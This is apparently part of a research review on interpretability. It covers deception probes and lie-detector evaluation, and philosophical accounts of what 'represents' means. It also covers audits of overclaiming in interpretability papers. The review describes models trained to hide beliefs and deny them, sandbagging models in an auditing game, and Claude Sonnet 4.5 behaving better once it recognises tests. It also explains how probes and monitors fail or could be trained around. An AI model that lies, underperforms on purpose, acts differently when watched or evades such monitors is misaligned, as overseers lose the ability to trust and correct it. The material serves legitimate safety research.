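*The Illusion of Intent* reports an even larger fall for probes that detect malicious intent, from an AUROC of 1.0 to below 0.10, after removing the most predictive words. The paper takes this as evidence that the probes rely on vocabulary. But losing useful clues would only lower the AUROC to about 0.5, which is chance. A score below 0.10 means the probes nearly always ranked malicious text below benign text, so removing the words must have left or created a misleading clue.

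### Why certain examples of lying are hard to get

To test whether a probe detects deception, researchers need examples they can confidently label as deceptive. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that nobody has enough such examples, for three reasons.

First, a habit can look like a strategy. A dog that whines at the door when it just wants to play gives its owner a false belief, but it may have learned only that whining opens doors. One way to tell is to check whether the dog behaves differently when the owner is obviously sceptical. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably acting out of habit too. To show otherwise, researchers would need to vary what Alice seems to know and check whether the model adapts.

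Second, many test scenarios invite the model to role-play. In one, the model is an agent guarding documents under the White House, and the President asks whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro said that everything was secure, but it began its reply by describing how it snapped to attention. The model may have treated the prompt as a writing exercise, and an author who writes a lying character isn't lying. The insider-trading test has the same problem, because its prompt gives the model an elaborate persona as a trading bot.

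Third, a prompt can change what the model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival company's model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. In the other role-play scenarios, telling it to stop role-playing nearly always worked. So when Gemini falsely says it is Qwen, it may believe what it is saying.

Researchers can avoid some of this by using only examples where the model writes down its plan to deceive. But a detector tested on those examples may be able to detect only the written plan, which is the telltale text problem again.

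Cooney and colleagues tried to build better examples. They trained 13 models to have a hidden belief or behaviour, to mention it in their written reasoning and to deny it in their answers. One model believes that the user is a woman. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it uses the feminine "allée". When asked whether the user is male or female, it reasons that it should deny knowing, and then denies it. The belief also affects the translation, so it is more than a trained reply to one question.

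They scored detectors by balanced accuracy, which averages accuracy on lies and accuracy on honest answers, so guessing gives 0.5. When they told the original models to lie, two kinds of activation probe and a classifier based on output probabilities had median scores of 0.81–0.85. On the trained models, the medians fell to 0.50–0.65. A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, but the researchers had selected models whose beliefs showed up in that reasoning. They point out that this circularity is hard to avoid, because showing that a model believes the opposite of what it says already requires some kind of lie detector.

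Newer probes do better on models of this kind. *Telling FIBS* (2026) tested eight models with hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations or underperforming at mathematics. The researchers removed each model's written reasoning, asked "Did you respond truthfully?", and applied a probe trained on that model's activations. For the model that underperforms at mathematics, AUROC was 0.63, but it rose to 0.93 when the previous turn contained the trigger for the hidden behaviour. For the model that invents citations, it rose from 0.91 to 0.99. Probes can therefore detect some lies without the model's written reasoning. But training a probe on the suspect model is easier than using one on a model that nobody has examined.

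### When a monitor only has to predict

Someone who wants to prevent harm may not care whether a probe detects lying, as long as its alarms tend to come before bad behaviour. This is one version of a wider argument for judging interpretability tools by their results. Cooney and colleagues call it the weak hope, in which a lie detector is one of several auditing tools and can be useful even if it responds to misbehaviour in general. Their strong hope is that a detector would support confident claims about beliefs, such as a 95% probability that a model does not believe it has a certain goal. They consider the weak hope plausible and the strong hope well out of reach.

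The weak hope is reasonable when an alarm leads to a closer look. Suppose one response in 1,000 is deceptive, and a monitor catches 73.2% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In a million responses, it would catch 732 of the 1,000 deceptive ones and raise 9,990 false alarms, so about 7% of its alarms would be right. That rate is far too low to conclude from an alarm alone that a model lied, but an auditor could find most of the deceptive responses by reading only the flagged ones, about 1% of the total.

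Those error rates have to be measured on cases like the ones the monitor will be used on, because they can change quickly. Von Klinski and colleagues found that several probes that did well in the basic version of their test ranked answers backwards when both kinds of answer followed the same prompt. The property that the monitor detects must also keep accompanying the bad behaviour. A probe that responds to words about cheating is useful while cheating models write such words, although a program that reads the text could do the same job. The probe stops being useful if a model learns to cheat without writing them, which training against the monitor would encourage.

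The defence is weakest when people treat the absence of an alarm as evidence that nothing is wrong. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes an exercise in which one team had to work out which models another team had trained to underperform. Deception probes gave clearly raised scores for a sandbagging model called Cedar across many evaluations, which helped the auditors even though they weren't sure what the probes had detected. But on tic-tac-toe, the scores were higher when Cedar played well than when it sandbagged.

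The probes gave no useful signal for Oak, another sandbagging model, and anyone who trusted them could have concluded that it wasn't sandbagging. The auditors avoided this mistake because they had first told Oak to sandbag by increasing amounts and found that the probe scores didn't rise.

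## Whether information must be used to count as represented

In the toy network with two hidden units, h1 is 1 when a photograph shows a dog and 0 when it doesn't, but the output depends only on h2. Two researchers could agree on these facts and still disagree about whether the network represents dogs. One may think it is enough that h1 carries the information, while the other thinks something in the network has to use it. Philosophers and neuroscientists had this argument long before large language models existed, and it is only partly about what "represent" means.

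### Information, usability and use

Baker and colleagues sort the positions into three levels. At the first level, an internal state represents anything it statistically depends on, as long as the dependence isn't spurious. By this standard, a person's heart rate represents how excited they are, and every hidden layer of a network represents the network's input. This usage is common in machine learning, where it lets researchers compare layers without first settling what a representation is.

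At the second level, the system must also be able to use the information. The information must be relevant to the system's goals, in a format the system could read, or both. The texture of a maze's walls is normally useless to a rat looking for food, but becomes useful if the rat can climb out. A successful linear probe belongs at this level because it shows how a system might work.

At the third level, the state must affect what the system does. When a monkey watches a field of moving dots and judges their overall direction, many parts of its brain carry information about the dots. Experimenters have changed monkeys' judgments by intervening on one area, MT, so activity in MT counts as representing the direction of motion.

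Baker and colleagues think the levels suit different research, so they don't rank them. Explaining a network's answer requires the third level, while retraining the network for another task requires only information in a usable format, whether or not the network uses it now. Their example is a person who has memorized a foreign phrase by its sound. The memory doesn't help the person understand anyone yet, but it will once they learn the language, and a researcher who counted only states already in use would miss it.

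Researchers presenting a poster at a neuroscience conference in 2024 asked visitors which level they thought at and which they published at. Nobody published at a higher level than the one they thought at, but some thought about use while publishing evidence of usability. The poll was small and informal, but it suggests one way that claims could go beyond the evidence. A researcher who thinks of representations as things the brain uses may write "represents" after showing only that something is decodable.

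"Use" is ambiguous, because a state can affect a later part of the system without affecting the system's behaviour. If a third unit copied h1 and the output depended on neither, that unit would use h1, but h1 would not affect the network's answers.

### Why the possibility of error matters

Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, describe the philosopher Fred Dretske's strict definition of information. A state carries the information that something is true only if the state, together with some background conditions, makes it certain. In the toy network, h2 is 1 on 500 images, which were all taken outdoors and 450 of which show a dog. So when h2 is 1, it carries the information that the photograph was taken outdoors, but not that it shows a dog. Other philosophers require only that the state raise the probability, and h2 meets this weaker condition for dogs because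 it raises the probability of a dog from 50% to 90%.

Neither definition explains how a state could be wrong. Under Dretske's definition, a state can't carry false information, so he tied representation to the information the state carried at the end of a learning period. Under the looser definition, a dog is present with 90% probability when h2 is 1, so the cases with no dog are expected and don't count as errors.

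In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) illustrates a problem with using correlation alone to decide what a unit represents. Harding imagines that BERT judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that it mistook "waltzes" for a verb. The researcher then finds a unit that is 1 for every verb and for the noun "waltzes", and 0 for every other word. The unit correlates strongly with "verb", but perfectly with "verb, or the noun 'waltzes'". Going by correlation alone, the second description is better, but the researcher's explanation requires the first, because under the second the unit made no mistake.

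This is a version of what philosophers call the disjunction problem, which *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) attributes to Jerry Fodor. Measuring the amount of information doesn't help. Baker and colleagues describe a person wearing prism glasses that flip the image reaching their eyes. The person reaches to the wrong side of things, although their visual system carries as much information about where things are as before.

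Harding therefore proposes three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property:

- *Information.* The activations carry information about the property.
- *Use.* The system uses that information to perform a given task.
- *Misrepresentation.* The activations could, at least in principle, get the property wrong.

She takes these from existing theories and doesn't offer them as necessary and sufficient conditions. Her main contribution is a way to test each one. A probe that works on new inputs establishes that the information is present. To test use, a researcher removes the information, leaves other properties alone, and checks that the output gets worse in the expected way. For example, a model might continue "the man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1% of the time. If it loses the information about number, both probabilities should move towards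 50%. If it switches to "was" and "were", the researcher has probably removed something else.

A researcher can test for misrepresentation by correcting the activations. If changing BERT's activations for "waltzes" to indicate a noun makes BERT more likely to accept the sentence, then the original activations misrepresented the word. This differs from having no representation, because if the activations carried no information about parts of speech, there would be nothing to correct.

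Harding's tests are ideals, because the removal of a property has to work for every plausible way the model could read it, and nobody can control for every other property. She suggests judging experiments by how close they come to meeting the tests. When Elazar and colleagues removed dependency labels from BERT, they fell far short of leaving other properties unchanged.

### Objections from a map of Toronto

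Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives four jointly sufficient conditions for a state to represent a feature: the state carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in producing that behaviour. These conditions resemble Harding's first two criteria, but Yetman doesn't tie representation to a particular task and leaves out misrepresentation.

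Yetman objects that tying representation to a task makes explanations too narrow. A map of Toronto helps explain how someone gets from Union Station to the Eaton Centre, but it equally helps explain how they get between any other two points in the city. This objection seems right for a general theory, and it suggests further experiments. If Lakretz and colleagues' two number units represent number in Yetman's broader sense, we might expect them to affect other choices that depend on number, such as the choice between "it" and "they".

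Harding includes misrepresentation because she wants representations to explain failures as well as successes. Yetman replies that accuracy alone explains neither. Someone with an accurate map will reliably get lost if they orient it with its compass reversed, while a map that is right only about the highways will serve a driver well if they stay on them.

These examples show that an error needn't cause a failure, but Harding already says that misrepresentation usually, not always, makes performance worse. Her criterion requires only that error be possible. The second map seems to support her, because we can call its side streets wrong only if maps can misrepresent. Yetman makes a stronger point when he says that the criterion isn't needed to diagnose whether something is a representation, since a researcher has to know what a state is about before checking whether it is wrong. Herrmann and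 Levinstein also call the criterion redundant for their purposes, which concern belief.

### Errors in a network that almost follows an algorithm

Harding returned to the question with Atticus Geiger and Thomas Icard in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, which argues that causal abstraction can meet all three criteria. Their example is a task with two shapes and two faces. The right answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. A simple algorithm computes

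B1 = whether the shapes match

B2 = whether the faces have the same expression

output = "yes" if B1 equals B2, otherwise "no"

B2 carries information about the faces, and the output depends on it. B2 can also be wrong. If somebody sets it to "different" when both faces are smiling, the algorithm gives the wrong answer. They suggest that when a network implements this algorithm, the part of its state that corresponds to B2 represents whether the expressions match, because it plays the same causal role.

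Trained networks usually match an algorithm only approximately. Suppose that one pair of different faces puts the network into the state it normally enters for matching faces, and it answers wrongly. We would naturally say that the network misrepresented the pair, but that depends on which algorithm we take it to implement. A second algorithm, in which B2 means "the faces match, or they are this particular pair", fits the network perfectly and makes the state correct. Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that, strictly speaking, the network implements this second algorithm. We can say that it misrepresented the pair only if we have a reason to prefer the simpler algorithm, even though it fits less well.

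They suggest two possible reasons. A larger system might treat the answer as a mistake and correct it, in which case the simpler algorithm describes the behavior the corrections are meant to produce. Or simpler algorithms might generally predict better. The first reason seems stronger for a single fixed network, because the second algorithm agrees with the simpler one on every other input and so predicts the network's outputs there equally well. Simplicity matters more when the claim also covers retrained copies of the network, which may not share the exception.

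### The same gap in brain decoding

Neuroscientists faced a similar problem when they began training classifiers on brain scans. A functional MRI scan measures activity in small blocks of tissue called voxels, and a linear classifier can often identify what a person is looking at from the pattern across voxels. In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) examine a common inference from such results, which they call the decoder's dictum. It holds that being able to decode information from a pattern of activity is strong evidence of what the pattern represents.

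The usual defence, also given for linear probes, is that a neuron can add up weighted inputs, so the brain could plausibly read whatever a linear classifier can. Ritchie and colleagues reply that linear classifiers are "informationally greedy", meaning that they exploit any difference between two conditions, whether or not the brain uses it.

One study decoded visual motion with 86% accuracy from the primary visual cortex (V1) but with only 65% accuracy from V5/MT+, an area that specializes in motion, even though most cells in V5/MT+ encode the direction of motion and fewer than half of those in V1 are sensitive to motion at all. Failure to decode can also mislead. Scans of one group of face-selective areas in macaques did not reveal whose face the animal was seeing, although single-cell recordings show that these areas strongly represent identity.

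Some of these failures come from the scanner, which blurs many cells together. Researchers can record every unit in an artificial network exactly, so the figures give us less reason to be pessimistic about probes. But better measurements don't solve the whole problem. *Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* describes a simulation in which researchers decoded the binary representation of numbers from their decimal features. A system that stores six as 110 doesn't store the digit 6, but a decoder can succeed because each form maps systematically onto the other. The probes that read black and white discs from OthelloGPT succeeded in a similar way.

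Linking decoding to behaviour gives better evidence that the brain uses the decoded information. In one experiment, people judged the category of shapes, and researchers could decode the category from both early visual cortex and a later area called the lateral occipital complex. Decoding worked on trials people got right and failed on trials they got wrong only in the later area, which suggests that people's answers depended on information there. Ritchie and colleagues still don't think this is enough, because a region's information can correlate with the information the brain uses even if the brain gets that information elsewhere. An intervention could test this, and precise interventions are much easier in a neural network than in a brain.

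### Testing each view on an idle unit

The views give different verdicts on h1.

| View | Does h1 represent "dog"? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Yes | It matches the label on every image |
| Usability | Yes, if dogs matter to a task the network might perform | A later layer could read it directly |
| Use | No | Removing it changes no outputs |
| Harding's criteria | No, for this task | Use fails, and correcting a faulty h1 would never improve an answer |
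| Yetman's conditions | Unclear | It plays no role in behaviour, but he doesn't say that it must |
| Causal abstraction | Not from a match alone | An algorithm can contain an idle variable too |
| Function acquired in training | Probably not | Training can't have shaped it while the output ignored it |

Yetman stays neutral on whether his conditions for representation are necessary. But he concludes that his map doesn't represent which ink was available at the factory where it was printed, because none of his behaviour relates to that fact. That conclusion follows only if representation requires a role in behaviour, and in that case h1 doesn't represent "dog" either.

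Under causal abstraction, an algorithm that has variables for "dog" and "outdoors" but outputs only "outdoors" matches the toy network perfectly. Swapping h1 between two runs never changes the network's output, and swapping "dog" never changes the algorithm's output. A perfect match therefore supports the claim that the network uses a concept only when the variable for that concept affects the algorithm's output, as B2 does.

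The last row comes from theories in which a state's content depends on its history. *The Concept of Representation in ML* describes the evolutionary version, in which a state represents something because systems of that kind evolved to use it in guiding successful behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training a language model is a similar selection process. But while the output doesn't depend on h1, adjusting the weights that feed into h1 can't reduce the network's error, so training on that error won't adjust them. The unit could have acquired a function only if the output had once depended on it. A difficulty for such theories is that two networks with identical weights could represent different things if one learned its weights and somebody typed them into the other.

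### Three different disagreements

Much of the disagreement in the table is about what "represented" means. Proponents of the informational view and the use view can agree about every experiment on h1, and they could both accept describing it as "decodable but unused". *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) makes this distinction by separating the formation of a representation from its use.

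The disagreement becomes substantive when "represents" is part of an explanation. The explanation "the network gave this answer because it represents dogs" is false of the toy network on any definition, since h1 had no effect on the answer. But the network may well be able to learn quickly to find dogs because it already represents them, even though h1 is idle. The philosopher Nicholas Shea argues that many explanations in cognitive science need internal states that have exploitable relations to the world and also interact in processes that serve a task; decodability isn't enough for explanations of that kind.

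A third question is what the state represents. This may be unclear even when everybody agrees that a system uses the state, because a state usually correlates with several things. Sometimes an experiment can settle the question, as it did for h2 with images where only one of "dog" and "outdoors" applied.

In other cases, testing more inputs doesn't settle what a state represents. Cells in a frog's brain respond to small, dark, moving spots and help it catch prey, but researchers still debate whether the cells represent food or small moving objects. Suppose a frog snaps at a moving piece of cardboard. Either its cells correctly represented a small moving object, or they misrepresented the cardboard as food. Both sides can predict the snap, so they need a further standard for what counts as a mistake. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (Wu, 2026) treats what determines a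 state's content and how the state can be wrong as separate problems, but here we can't explain how the state can be wrong without first establishing what determines its content.

Truth probes raise both kinds of question. If a variable in a model nearly always followed common belief where it conflicts with the truth, "common belief" would be the better name for the variable. If the variable followed the truth except on a few popular misconceptions, it might represent truth with occasional errors, or it might represent something else correctly. Harding's test could give different results for different tasks. Correcting the variable on a popular misconception should improve the model's answers in a factual quiz, but it could make the model worse at predicting text by people who share the misconception.

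## How often papers claim more than their evidence shows

Researchers disagree about what "represents" requires, so a reader of a paper that uses the word often can't tell how much the experiments established. Joshi and colleagues ran a pilot study to find out how common this problem is. They took 186 claims from 50 papers on model internals and compared the wording of each claim with the method behind it.

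### A three-rung scale for methods and verbs

They placed both the methods and the wording on Pearl's causal scale.

| Rung | Question | Methods | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Association | Does A correlate with B? | Linear probes, records of which features are active | "correlates with", "predicts", "is decodable from" |
| 2. Intervention | Does changing A change B? | Ablation, activation patching, steering | "causally affects", "mediates", "is sufficient for" |
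| 3. Counterfactual | For this input, would changing A have changed B? | Tests that a part is necessary, proofs that a mechanism is unique | "encodes", "represents", "computes", "stores", "the circuit" |

A claim's gap is the rung of its wording minus the rung of its method, or zero if the method's rung is at least as high. Suppose a probe predicts whether a noun is plural with 85% accuracy, and the paper says that the model "encodes" number. The wording is on rung 3 and the method is on rung 1, so the gap is 2. If a paper reports that patching a few attention heads changes the answer, and calls those heads "the circuit", the wording is on rung 3 and the method is on rung 2, so the gap is 1. Patching shows that changing these heads is enough to change the answer, but "the" suggests that changing any other set of heads would not be.

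Of the 185 claims that could be scored, 53.5% had a gap, with a 95% interval of about 44–63%. The gap was one rung for 41.1% of claims and two rungs for 12.4%. The rate was 53.3% in abstracts and 52.9% elsewhere, so lack of space in abstracts doesn't explain the gaps.

The two-rung figure looks small only because just 36 claims rested on observation alone, and no others could have had a two-rung gap. Of those 36, 23 (64%) used wording from the top rung. Papers that rely on probes therefore often say "encodes" when they have only a probe result. No claim rested on a rung 3 method, so every use of "encodes" or "the circuit" counted as a gap.

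### How far to trust the figure

The language model Claude Opus 4.5 read the papers, extracted the claims and assigned the rungs, while people defined the rungs and reviewed the worked examples that guided it. Seven models then classified the same claims again. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.66 for methods and 0.56 for wording. Joshi and colleagues had set 0.6 as the threshold for substantial agreement, so agreement on wording fell short.

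The share of claims with a gap ranged from 34% to 66% depending on the model. Claude Opus 4.5 found gaps in only 41.9% of claims when given a fixed prompt instead of an interactive session with human oversight. The 44–63% interval accounts only for variation in which papers were sampled, so the real uncertainty is larger.

A hedged claim such as "may encode" got the same rating as "encodes", because someone skimming an abstract may miss the hedge. This rule probably made little difference, since the coding notes mention an explicit hedge for only 3 of the 99 claims with gaps. Naming conventions mattered more. "The circuit" may mean only "the circuit we found", and counting 12 claims with such conventional wording as free of gaps lowers the rate to 47%.

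Joshi and colleagues say the gap rate isn't evidence that the findings are unreliable. One paper they used to train the coders had gaps of one and two rungs, yet several groups had replicated its results.

### A verb that fits on two rungs

The scale puts "represents" on the top rung, but the informational view that Baker and colleagues describe would put it on the bottom rung. If a paper trains a probe and concludes that "the model represents number", its claim is two rungs above its evidence on the scale but matches its evidence on the informational view.

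Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often use "encodes" to mean "is decodable from", but their own materials treat the word inconsistently. The codebook puts "encodes" on rung 3, while the checklist they offer to authors gives "X encodes Y" as an example of an association. An author could therefore follow the checklist, write "encodes" after a probe experiment, and be counted under the codebook as claiming two rungs more than the evidence shows.

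So part of the 53.5% depends on what a few words mean, and counting the gaps by verb would show how large that part is. Even 47% isn't a firm lower limit. The audit is good evidence that the field's wording is ambiguous, but much weaker evidence that researchers believe more than they have shown.

### Ten papers and their unstated assumptions

A paper can report an intervention, describe it with a rung 2 verb, and still claim too much if its conclusion depends on an unstated assumption. For example, inferring from a patch that a model normally uses a direction assumes that the patch didn't activate a dormant pathway. Economists call this kind of assumption an identification assumption, because without it the data would fit more than one causal explanation.

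Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, checked ten papers for them. The sample included the studies of Alpaca's price comparisons and Claude's Golden Gate feature. One person coded each paper on four questions:

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Does the abstract make a causal claim? | Two explicitly, eight by implication, none with a stated basis for identifying the cause |
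| Does the main text state the assumptions? | None in a section of their own, six in part, four not at all |
| Does the paper test whether an assumption is false? | None fully, three in part, seven not at all |
| Does a good score stand in for the assumptions? | Five yes, three in part, two no |

The last question is whether a paper uses a score, such as a large patching effect, to support a causal claim without saying what else must be true for the claim to follow. Two papers avoided this, and both were about how such scores can mislead.

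The missing sections are weak evidence of a problem, because interpretability researchers don't customarily write them and six of the papers discussed some assumptions elsewhere. Lin and Liu also chose the papers deliberately, so the counts aren't an estimate of how common the practice is.

In a follow-up, two coders assessed 30 papers from their abstracts and basic details such as titles and venues, and again found no dedicated sections. Lin and Liu treat this as their most robust result, but that material can't show whether a paper contains such a section. The coders also found a score standing in for assumptions in 19 or 26 of the papers, depending on how their disagreements were resolved. Abstracts are weak evidence for this too, since the full papers may state the assumptions.

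### Choosing words that match the experiment

Both audits come with rules for authors. Joshi and colleagues ask them to

- name the quantity they estimated, such as a probe's accuracy for plural nouns at layer 8
- compare the rung of the method with the rung of the claim, and either run a stronger experiment or choose a weaker verb if the claim is higher
- list the alternatives they haven't ruled out
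- say what they varied, such as prompts or ways of ablating, and which models and tasks the claim covers.

Lin and Liu would add a numbered list of assumptions. Authors would test each one, show how the conclusion changes if it fails, or say what finding would count against it.

These three invented examples show how the choice of verb works in practice.

| Overclaim | Experiment | Wording that fits |
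|---|---|---|
| "Layer 12 encodes sarcasm." | A linear probe labels 88% of new tweets correctly. Always guessing the commonest label gets 60%. | "Sarcasm is linearly decodable from layer 12 on these tweets." |
| "We identify the circuit that compares dates." | Patching six attention heads changes the answer on 71% of 500 prompts from one template. Patching six random heads changes 4%. | "Patching these six heads is often enough to change the answer in this template." |
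| "A politeness variable controls the model's tone." | Adding a direction raises the share of polite replies from 40% to 75%. Random directions of the same length leave it at 41%. | "Adding this direction makes replies more polite." |

The rewritten claims are short enough for an abstract. They are also clearer than a hedge like "may encode", which doesn't tell readers what is uncertain.

Further experiments could justify stronger wording. The sarcasm probe may have learned to detect exclamation marks, so it needs a test on sarcastic tweets without them and sincere tweets with them. "Compares dates" describes an operation, so the researchers could swap the values of a hypothesised variable that represents which date is earlier, then check whether the model's answers match the proposed algorithm's predictions. Justifying the phrase "the circuit" would also require a search for other sets of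 heads that have the same effect. The politeness direction needs a removal test like the one for sentiment.

Hu and colleagues recommend a similar step from causal relevance to causal role, which means predicting what an intervention should change and what it should leave unchanged. In their example, briefly silencing one brain region in zebra finches disrupts the bird's song immediately, but permanently destroying the region causes only a temporary deficit. The sudden silencing also disrupts regions downstream, so its effect doesn't show what the silenced region does.

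Several kinds of evidence together may still not establish a component's role. In *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) studied attention heads in the language model Qwen2.5-7B as it added and subtracted times. Removing five heads damaged the model's answers, and a simple classifier could read information about the task from the selected heads. Restoring the leading head's normal activation over the prompt repaired 82% of the damage caused by removing that head.

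Saying that this head causes the model to add would be an overclaim, because its activation seems to carry general context from the prompt. When Quirke copied the activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt, the log-probability of the addition prompt's answer rose by 1.209. In a control where both prompts used the same operation, the log-probability of the source prompt's answer rose by 1.338. The full transfer test covered only about 8 of 15 combinations of model and task, and other components might still carry the operation.

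Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, doubt that authors can fix the problem alone. They describe two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory explanations of the same behaviour. A third paper later found that both were partly right but had used methods that couldn't be compared. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues propose a public platform where researchers can attach replications, failed attempts and criticisms to published claims, and use these to develop guidelines. They also warn that passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigour.

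### Judging tools by results

Some researchers think much of this effort is misdirected. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda and colleagues (2025) explain why their team at Google DeepMind gave up on completely reverse-engineering networks. They now choose a measurable proxy task that should track progress towards a larger goal, and use whatever method works best on it.

Their main example is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had dropped to 0%, but the model had also become much better at recognizing tests. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for awareness of being tested, the rate rose to about 8%. The auditors learned this important fact without a theory of what "represents" means.

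However, the example also shows why the meaning of a direction can matter. A footnote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* notes that the vector might contain concepts related to misalignment, so subtracting it could have caused the bad behaviour instead of revealing it. The team doubts that this happened, but the 8% is evidence about the model's ordinary behaviour only if it didn't.

Joshi and colleagues object more generally that a tool can succeed on a task for several reasons, some of which will stop applying when the inputs change. Success on one distribution supports a prediction about another only if the evidence rules out the reasons that would stop applying.

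In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained probes on ordinary data and tested them on eight altered datasets. Some of the altered texts were in another language, and others replaced historical figures with cartoon characters. On these datasets, probes built on sparse autoencoder features often did worse than plain logistic regression on the model's activations.

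This example supports the pragmatic side as well. The DeepMind team had expected SAE probes to generalize better, and testing on changed data was enough to show that they didn't. The team says it learned far more from tests on tasks than from measures of reconstruction. Logistic regression, the better method, wasn't guaranteed to have found the model's own variables either.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, similarly found that probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks failed on long inputs when trained on short ones. This can happen, for example, when a probe averages its scores over all tokens. Suppose it gives 5 to each of 20 harmful tokens and 0 to the rest. The average is 1 in a prompt of 100 tokens, but only 0.01 in a prompt of 10,000.

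One of the new probe designs uses the highest-scoring tokens instead of an average, which helped on long inputs. Handling other changes also required more varied training data. Attackers who adapted to the probes still often succeeded. Joshi and colleagues praise this paper's wording because its claims are about how well probes perform, not what Gemini represents.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* warns against optimizing too hard for a proxy, but a forum reply, *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, objects that in practice pursuing a metric crowds out understanding. That risk is real, but a proxy task tests understanding when it is a prediction that follows from a hypothesis about the model, such as what a certain intervention will do.

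The pragmatic approach works best where developers can keep collecting new examples and retesting their tools, as with requests to a chatbot. It is much harder to apply to future models, or to deception that nobody has managed to label, as the work on lie monitors found. Trusting a tool in those cases requires an explanation of why it works, which will usually include a claim about what the model represents or uses.
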